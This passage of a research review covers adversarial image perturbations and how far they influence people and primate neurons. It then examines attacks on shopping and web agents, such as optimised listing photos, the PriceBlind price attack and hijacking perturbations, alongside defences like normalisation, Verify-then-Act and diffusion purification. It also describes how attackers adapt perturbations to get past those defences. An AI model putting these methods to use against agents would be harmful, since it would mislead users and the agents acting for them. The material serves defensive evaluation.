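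The likely reason is that the self-attention network relies more on shape. When an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, this network classifies it by shape somewhat more often than the convolutional one does (46.9% against 41.7%). Its perturbations also tend to follow the edges in a photograph, and people were more likely to choose an image whose perturbation contained stronger edges. That correlation was weak (0.16), so edges explain only a little of people's choices. The finding fits an informal observation by Elsayed and colleagues in 2018 that many of their perturbations seemed to work by breaking up or strengthening the outlines of objects.

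For the backpack seller, this means a perturbation computed on a modern encoder might influence people slightly more than one computed on an older network. But Veerabadran and colleagues didn't test a VLM's encoder, and the networks they compared differed in more than their use of shape.

### Whether people can guess the machine's label

A separate dispute concerns images that look like nonsense to people but that networks label confidently. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had named each picture and asked them to guess the name. Given a choice between the machine's label and a random one, people picked the machine's 74% of the time. When they had to choose from 48 labels, 88% of participants still agreed with the machine more often than chance. Results were similar for digits with altered pixels, photographs with a noisy patch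 in one corner and computer models of objects with strange textures.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) showed in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the 88% figure is easy to misread. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person guessing at random would match the machine on about one image. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those with exactly one. By that method, 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing. The average participant matched the machine on 10% of images, well above the 2% expected by chance, but no participant matched it on as many as half.

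They also argued that people were making educated guesses from colour and simple shapes. One picture showed a glowing orange curve, which the network labelled a volcano. "Volcano" is easy to pick from random labels, but much harder to pick from "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which also fit an orange curve. When choosing among four similarly plausible labels, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, where chance would give 25%. With random alternatives, they agreed 49.8% of the time. In another experiment, people did no better than chance on static-like images that the researchers had generated themselves.

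This second test may be too hard, just as the first was too easy. Dujmović and colleagues picked the competing labels by their own judgement of what each picture resembled. In a later experiment with labels chosen this way, people matched the networks less often than chance, so the labels must have drawn people towards other answers. Agreement evidently depends heavily on the alternatives offered, and neither set of labels neutrally measures how similar people and networks are. The low agreement is still informative, because the networks chose from all 1,000 of their labels, including the competing ones.

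Most of these images are also unlike a slightly altered product photograph, because their patterns are easy to see. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could find the gibbon in the panda picture even with only two labels to choose from.

The paired experiments of 2023 answer part of the objection. Both pictures in a pair contain the same colours and shapes apart from a small perturbation, and in Experiment 4 people answered two opposite questions about the same pair, so a lucky choice of labels can't explain the result. However, the evidence supports Dujmović and colleagues on the size of the effect, which they had already called small in the 2018 work. People answer in the network's direction more often than chance, but the rate is 52%, far below 85%.

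### Networks trained to resist perturbations

All the perturbations so far came from networks with ordinary training. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used networks that had undergone adversarial training, in which a program repeatedly perturbs the training images to cause errors and the network learns to label them correctly anyway. The network can then no longer rely on patterns that a tiny change would erase. Only a larger or better-placed change will alter its answer, and that change is often meaningful to people too.

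Gaziv and colleagues measured perturbations by their ℓ2 size, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Unlike ε, this limits the total change and lets some pixels change much more than others. Their images had 224 × 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, so the greatest possible distance between two images was about 388. Two ordinary photographs were typically about 130 apart. They trained their most effective network to withstand perturbations of size 3, roughly equal to shifting every value by 2 on the scale from 0 to 255. They used it to compute perturbations of various sizes, concentrating on those up to 30. Random noise of size 30 doesn't stop people recognising a photograph.

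The researchers recruited 119 people online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds without a mask, then participants chose from nine categories, such as dog, frog, bird and crab. Perturbations of size 30 from an ordinary network had little effect, but with the adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original photograph. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The method also worked on photographs collected from the internet and social media (55%).

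This is consistent with the small effects in the 2023 paired experiments. Naming one of nine animals is an insensitive test for a perturbation that would shift a close comparison by two points, so an ordinary network's perturbations could easily appear to have no effect.

The adversarially trained network also predicted people's answers fairly well. Perturbations typically had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as they changed the network's. Perturbations made with a network trained to withstand perturbations of size 10 changed people's answers less at each size than those made with the network trained at size 3.

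### Whether the subject is still the same

A perturbation of size 30 is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs. Spread evenly over the image, though, it would change each pixel value by about 20 out of 255, somewhat more than the limit of 16 in the paired experiments.

But the program could use the whole allowance to change 1,200 pixels by half of their full range and leave the rest alone. That is about 2% of the image, or a patch 35 pixels wide, which is enough room to draw a beak or an eye. In practice the changes are more spread out, but a low total doesn't prevent a program from adding something recognisable.

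Elsayed and colleagues' assumption that a perturbed photograph keeps its original label is hard to maintain when nine in ten answers have changed. If most people see a bird where there used to be a dog, it is reasonable to say the picture now shows a bird. The changes made using the network may have given the picture a new subject instead of deceiving people about the old one.

The results on viewing time don't justify the assumption. Gaziv and colleagues found similar effects when they showed the images for between 100 and 800 milliseconds. They didn't report giving people unlimited time, or asking whether the original and altered pictures showed the same animal. The matching task that Cherep and colleagues used for visible edits would be useful here. If people could still match each altered dog to its original, the claim that the perturbation had fooled them would be more convincing.

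A limit on how much the pixels can change therefore has the same weakness as the similarity scores described earlier. It would rule out an image of an unchanged backpack on a forest trail but allow one in which a dog had turned into a bird.

Smaller perturbations raise less doubt about the image's subject. At a size of about 9, equivalent to shifting every pixel value by roughly 6, people chose the targeted category about 10% of the time. That is far below 60%, but it suggests that perturbations made with adversarially trained networks can influence people more than those made with ordinary networks, even at sizes similar to those in the paired experiments. Nobody appears to have tested them in a paired experiment with unlimited viewing time, which would allow a direct comparison.

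### Effects on the brain

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues looked for effects in the brain itself. They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, an area at the highest stage of the visual system for recognising objects, in three macaques. On the first day they recorded how small groups of neurons responded to more than 10,000 photographs. Overnight they fitted an adversarially trained network to predict those responses and used it to compute perturbations for new photographs. On the second day they tested the perturbed photographs on the same monkey.

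In one test, a recording site had responded to ordinary photographs with 54 to 294 electrical pulses per second. The perturbed versions raised its average response to 514, while responses at neighbouring sites changed little. In tests with more complicated targets, the intended change was on average 2.6 times as large as the side effects. The perturbations still worked when the researchers showed a rapid series of details from one scene to imitate eye movements. The changes to the images were nearly invisible to the researchers.

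These results show that a slight change to an image can strongly affect the activity of neurons deep in the visual system. The researchers didn't measure perception or behaviour, so the results don't show that the monkeys saw anything different. The researchers suggest that many patterns of activity may correspond to the same perception, in which case even a large change in these neurons' activity might go unnoticed. They also speculate that the method could affect connected areas such as the amygdala, which would be more relevant to liking and trust, but they haven't tested this.

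A seller couldn't use this method, because it requires electrodes in the viewer's brain and a day of recordings. Each perturbation also has to be tailored to both the photograph and the neurons. The model predicted that adding a single fixed pattern to every photograph would have no net effect.

Brain scans suggest that ordinary perturbations have little effect on people. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2018), in *Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images*, scanned three people, including a member of the research team, while they looked at 40 photographs and altered versions of them. In the early visual areas, the similarity between responses to the original and altered images largely followed how similar the images looked to people. AlexNet's internal activity didn't match its own labels in the same way. With so few people and photographs, the study could find broad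 patterns, but perhaps not an effect as small as the one in the paired experiments.

*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) tested computer models fitted to human brain scans, using perturbations (ε = 5) that a pilot test had shown to be too small for people to detect. Adversarially trained models again behaved more like the brain than standard ones. The paper says the effect of such perturbations on actual brain responses is unknown.

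*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) reports that networks trained both to label images and to match activity recorded from the human visual system resisted perturbations better than ordinary networks. They also did better than networks trained to match random signals or responses to the wrong images. Matching a later visual area helped more than matching an earlier one. People's resistance may therefore come partly from how the brain represents objects, and not only from the limits of their eyesight, which Zhou and Firestone had proposed as an explanation for the faintest perturbations.

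### From naming to choosing

The people in these experiments said what they saw or which picture looked more like a cat, not which backpack they would buy or which candidate they trusted. Elsayed and colleagues suggested in 2018 that someone might alter a politician's photograph to make the person seem less trustworthy. Five years later, Veerabadran and colleagues still described this as an open question.

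The results for cats and dogs may not carry over to judgments of trustworthiness or quality. Cats and dogs have distinctive shapes, and the most effective perturbations seem to work partly through edges. Trustworthiness and quality have no single outline for a perturbation to suggest, but they may depend on small differences in expression, texture or contrast, which a perturbation could plausibly alter.

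The paired design would be easy to adapt. A researcher could use CLIP to perturb a backpack photograph towards the phrase "premium quality", mirror the perturbation for the second version, and ask people which bag they would rather buy. Asking in other trials which bag looked cheaper would show whether people were responding to the meaning of the phrase or to the clearer picture. The test would need about 4,900 independent judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 52%, more than the 1,920 that Cherep and colleagues collected in their main experiment with people.

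Even if the effect carried over to a shop, it would probably be weaker there. The paired test is about as sensitive as possible, because the two pictures are otherwise identical. In a Bradley–Terry model, choosing one version 52% of the time corresponds to a utility advantage of 0.08. If a backpack's utility is 2.0 higher than its rival's in half of the comparisons and 2.0 lower in the other half, adding 0.08 raises the share of comparisons it wins from 50% to only 50.8%.

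Veerabadran and colleagues warn that a weak effect on each person can still matter across a large population, since a program can produce perturbations automatically. Over a million such choices, an extra 0.8 percentage points would mean 8,000 more sales. But a seller can influence human shoppers much more by visibly editing photographs, which people chose over the originals about three times out of four. Perturbations make more sense against an agent, whose choices they can shift far more. Having a shopper compare the original listings would therefore be a reasonable safeguard against a perturbation from an ordinary network, but a poor one against an attractive background.

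## Reducing the effect and judging whether a defence works

A shopper who checks an agent's choice by looking at the photographs will often prefer the same edited ones, so a defence against visible edits has to change the pictures or limit how much the agent relies on them. Cherep and colleagues tried image normalisation, which edits the competing images to look alike before the agent chooses. It reduces the advantage of an optimised photograph but doesn't remove it. Other researchers have tested defences against perturbations, and several lose much of their effect once the attacker plans for them.

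### How image normalisation works

Suppose an agent has to choose between two hotels. One has an ordinary photograph of its lobby, and the other has an optimised photograph with palms, velvet armchairs and amber light. Normalisation adds three steps before the choice:

1. A model receives both photographs and looks for every important visual difference between them.
2. It writes editing instructions to remove those differences one by one while leaving the hotel's structure unchanged.
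3. An image editor applies the instructions, and the agent compares the results.

The researchers ran these steps either once or three times. They tried repeated passes because a search builds up its changes over many rounds, and a single edit may not undo them all. After three passes, agents' choices between original and optimised images were closer to even than after one pass or none, but the optimised images kept some of their advantage.

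### More contradictory answers

Normalisation also made agents contradict themselves more often by changing their answer when the two images were swapped. Cherep and colleagues counted these pairs as a third outcome in this experiment and treat the increase as further evidence that normalisation helps.

That is reasonable if the two lobbies have become about equally attractive, because the order of the photographs then decides the choice. But agents would also contradict themselves more if the editing had erased real differences between the hotels. Replacing both photographs with grey squares would produce an even split, but the agent would learn nothing about either hotel.

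The increase also makes the choice probabilities harder to interpret. Suppose an agent sees 100 pairs of images, each in both orders. It picks the optimised image both times in 70 pairs, the original both times in 15, and a different image each time in 15. If normalisation changes these numbers to 50, 11 and 39, the optimised image still wins 82% of the pairs with a consistent answer, the same as before. Normalisation has made more of the agent's choices inconsistent without weakening its preference in the rest. If the numbers instead become 40, 25 and 35, the optimised image wins only 62% of the consistent pairs, so that preference has weakened too.

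### The experiment with 40 people

In the third human experiment, 40 people each made 40 choices between an original and an optimised image, after three passes of normalisation. The paper's regression compares these 1,600 choices with 656 made without normalisation, which appear to come from the first human experiment.

For hotels, the regression estimates that, without normalisation, the original image is chosen with probability 0.280 and the optimised image with probability 0.720, a difference of 0.440. Three passes of normalisation raise the original image's probability by 0.150 to 0.430 and lower the optimised image's to 0.570. The same calculation for the other tasks gives these results:

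| Task | Optimised image chosen, no normalisation | Optimised image chosen, three passes | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 72.0% | 57.0% | 15.0 |
| Houses | 76.2% | 56.8% | 19.4 |
| Job candidates | 82.6% | 58.0% | 24.6 |
| Products | 66.1% | 49.9% | 16.2 |

On average, the optimised image's lead over an even split shrank from 24 percentage points to 5, and for products it disappeared. In the other three tasks, the optimised image was still chosen about 57% of the time, which probably reflects a real preference. If those tasks account for 1,200 of the choices, the standard error is about 1.4 points, and it would have to be more than twice as large for chance to be a good explanation. The estimates of how much the lead shrank in each task are less precise. The estimate for hotels has a standard error of about 4 points, and none of the other tasks differs significantly from it.

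The main weakness is that different people judged the two sets of images, so a less attentive second group would produce the same result as a successful defence. The regression also has no term for the search method, so a different mix of methods in the two experiments could account for part of the fall. Showing both kinds of pair to the same participants, in random order, would remove these doubts.

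### The honest photograph changes too

Cherep and colleagues used their similarity scores to examine how normalisation changes the images. Normalisation made the two images in a pair more alike and brought the optimised ones closer to their originals. However, the originals also changed, taking on some features of their optimised counterparts.

The editor might therefore add amber lamps to the photograph of the plain lobby. An agent could avoid misleading its user by showing the uploaded pictures after it has chosen, but it would still have based its choice on lamps that don't exist. Invented amenities are a worse problem. If an optimised photograph of a house contains a false pool, the editor can remove the difference by deleting the pool or by adding one to the other house's photograph. Either edit would even out the agent's choices, but adding a pool would make both photographs false.

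Someone also has to decide which differences are irrelevant, and in this experiment the researchers did so when they wrote the prompts. The hotel prompt lists objects, features, lighting and decor among the differences to remove, the house prompt also lists landscaping, and the job-candidate prompt includes clothing and accessories. None of the prompts mentions what the user asked for. An editor following them could remove a desk that a business traveller needs, a garden that really exists or a candidate's headscarf.

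A narrower rule could follow California's distinction for property photographs and standardise only light, colour, angle and cropping. This would keep real gardens and desks in the picture, but it would also keep the fake pool. A marketplace could set such a rule for every listing, though it may have its own reasons to favour some sellers. Letting customers decide avoids that conflict of interest, but few will want to list everything that shouldn't matter in a picture of a hotel.

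Normalising a full page also requires many edits. Thirteen listings form 78 pairs, so three passes over every pair, with both images edited once per pass, would require 468 edits and produce twelve different versions of each photograph. Editing all the listings to match one common style would take fewer, but Cherep and colleagues tested only pairs.

### Checking the price before buying

Qian and Kang tested a defence called Verify-then-Act against PriceBlind, their attack that makes an agent buy an expensive item when the customer asked for a cheap one. The defence requires a separate check to confirm critical facts, such as the price, before the agent may click. They compared it with simple image processing and with Robust-CLIP and AdPO, two methods that train a model to resist perturbations.

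| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy on clean pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 96% |
| JPEG compression | 72% | 94% |
| Blur | 68% | 92% |
| Robust-CLIP | 58% | 93% |
| AdPO | 53% | 95% |
| Verify-then-Act | 12% | 88% |
| Verify-then-Act with Robust-CLIP | 9% | 87% |

Verify-then-Act is by far the most effective defence, but it adds about 16 mistakes per 200 ordinary purchases. Whether it is worth using depends on how common attacks are. Without a defence, the agent chooses correctly on 96% of clean pages and at most 18% of attacked ones. With Verify-then-Act, it chooses correctly on about 88% of both. If all mistakes are equally bad, the defence is worth using once attackers have altered more than about 10% of pages. That threshold would be lower if many of the extra mistakes are refusals to buy, since a refusal harms the customer less than buying a $200 item instead of a $50 one. Adding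 Robust-CLIP may not help, because the difference between 12% and 9% is only about 6 scenarios out of 200.

This defence works only when there is a fact to check, such as a price limit or, if the listing gives the volume, a request for a 25-litre bag. It can't stop amber light from influencing the choice when both hotels meet the traveller's stated requirements, so it offers little protection against the edits that Cherep and colleagues studied. Qian and Kang don't report rebuilding their attack to get past the check, and they point out that an attacker could target the software that reads the price.

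### Relying on data instead of pictures

An agent can also read the page's code, which contains the price as text. In a preliminary test by Qian and Kang, PriceBlind's success rate was 82% when the agent had only a screenshot, 52% when it also had the code, and 13% when it had only the code. Adding the code therefore helped much less than replacing the screenshot with it. Qian and Kang don't report how often these agents chose correctly on clean pages, so the effect of removing screenshots on their normal accuracy is unknown.

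Leaving out photographs is likely to be a serious drawback for goods that people choose by eye. As a compromise, an agent could narrow the options by price, rating and specifications, then look at photographs of the few that remain. The test doesn't cover this sequence. Filtering first would stop an attractive photograph from winning the sale for a listing that fails the customer's requirements, but the remaining listings would be closely matched, which is when a photograph probably has the most influence. Text isn't a safe substitute either, since rewritten descriptions produced most of the effect in the attack by Jiang and colleagues.

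### Cleaning perturbed images

Because a perturbation depends on a precise pattern of pixel values, another defence is to disturb that pattern. The simplest way is to add random noise, but enough noise to stop the attack can also stop the agent from doing its job. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, noise of up to 16/255 cut the attack's success rate from 91.9% to 45.7%, but also cut the agent's accuracy on clean tasks from 100% to 58.5%. (Accuracy started at 100% because the researchers kept only tasks the agent could already complete.) Three existing guards that monitor the agent left the attack's success rate at 86.5% or higher.

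Diffusion purification adds noise to an image, then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise and, ideally, the adversarial perturbation. Lin, Guo and colleagues tested this in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) on an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B. The agent saw a mock shop page with five products and had to pick the one the customer had named. The attacker altered the photograph of a wrong product by up to 64/255, enough for people to see, and made the perturbation robust to the compression and resizing that websites apply.

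The researchers first attacked the agent without regard to the defence. They then recomputed each perturbation with the defence in place.

| Defence | Accuracy lost on clean pages | Accuracy, attacker unaware of defence | Accuracy, attacker aware of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Purification, uniform noise | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Purification, more noise in one region | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
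| The same with stronger noise elsewhere | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

The three kinds of purification look almost equally good against an unaware attacker but differ widely against an aware one. The version with the strongest noise does best against the aware attacker, though it probably loses a little more accuracy on clean pages. These figures come from only 60 attacked pages, so the 57.5% could plausibly be between 45% and 70%. The true figures for purification may also be lower, because its random noise makes gradients harder to use and a better attack might succeed more often. But the aware attacker optimised each perturbation on the same page used in the test, which a real seller usually couldn't do.

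Some purifiers shrink the whole page to 256 × 256 pixels, which lowered accuracy on clean pages by 16.5 points. Processing the page in overlapping tiles at full size lowered it by 3 points and took about a second each time.

A purifier that works on one task can fail on another. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) introduced DiffCAP and tested it on image captioning, answering questions about images, and classification. Lin and colleagues reproduced its published classification results, with about 80% accuracy under attack, but it kept only 30.0% accuracy on their shop pages. The perturbations there were 16 times as large, which could explain much of the drop.

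Purification has no obvious effect on visible edits, because a good purifier preserves whatever a person would recognise in the photograph, including the forest trail behind the backpack.

### Asking the user

An agent could ask its user to confirm a purchase. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested human oversight of agents on web pages with manipulative designs and found that supervising an agent can narrow people's attention and add to their mental effort. A user may therefore approve a choice without noticing what influenced it. Asking what the user needs before the search seems more useful than asking for approval afterwards, because it gives the agent facts to check products against.

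Warning users about suspicious pictures would help them, but models do this poorly. In the detection test by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 missed most of the perturbed pictures.

### A protocol for judging a defence

A fair test must include an attacker who knows about the defence. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that researchers usually use fixed attacks, which are not adapted to the defence, when they test defences against commands hidden in web pages. The same practice can make image defences look much stronger than they are. Lin and colleagues cite a result by Seip and Hein in which JPEG compression cut an attack's success from 93.3% to 21.6%, but recomputing the perturbation with compression in place raised it to 53.3%. The attack also needs enough time to succeed. Lin and colleagues tripled the length of theirs to check whether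 this would lower accuracy further.

Cherep and colleagues tested normalisation only on images from searches that had run without it. A stricter test would repeat the CVPO search and normalise each pair before the judges see it. With three challengers per round and three passes per pair, this would add roughly 300 edits to the 50 or so images that a search normally needs, which a determined seller could afford. The search might well find images that still sway the judges, because the editor is told to leave the subject alone. Changes to the backpack itself would survive normalisation, so the judges would favour them more often. Researchers would have to repeat the matching experiment on the new images and check for added pockets as well as for a different bag.

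Measuring clean accuracy requires questions with right answers, which a choice between two pleasant hotels doesn't have. Researchers could create such questions by stating a requirement that only one picture meets, such as a desk in the room or a laptop sleeve in the bag. If the agent still picks that picture in both orders after normalisation, the relevant information has survived. More contradictory answers across the two orders on evenly matched pairs would then be a good sign. If the agent starts to miss the desk, the defence has produced its even split by destroying information.

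Defences should also be compared at settings that lose the same amount of accuracy on clean images. Almost any defence can stop more attacks by degrading the image further, so its success rate alone is not enough to judge it. Lin and colleagues adjusted the simpler methods until they lost about as much accuracy on clean pages as purification did, then compared them under attack. It would be useful to compare normalisation with an agent that ignores the photographs altogether. If that agent meets customers' requirements just as often, the editing is not worth doing.

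Finally, the test needs material that was not used to design the defence or the attack. Lin and colleagues held back pages with entirely different kinds of product. On these pages, against an attacker unaware of the defence, accuracy was 83.2% with purification and 44.0% with the best simple method. They found a similar gap on an older model from the same family. In some of their tests, Seip and Hein placed each altered picture in all five positions on the page, five times each, with different rivals. A test of normalisation should do the same with new photographs and include models from companies whose products were not used to guide the search or edit the images.
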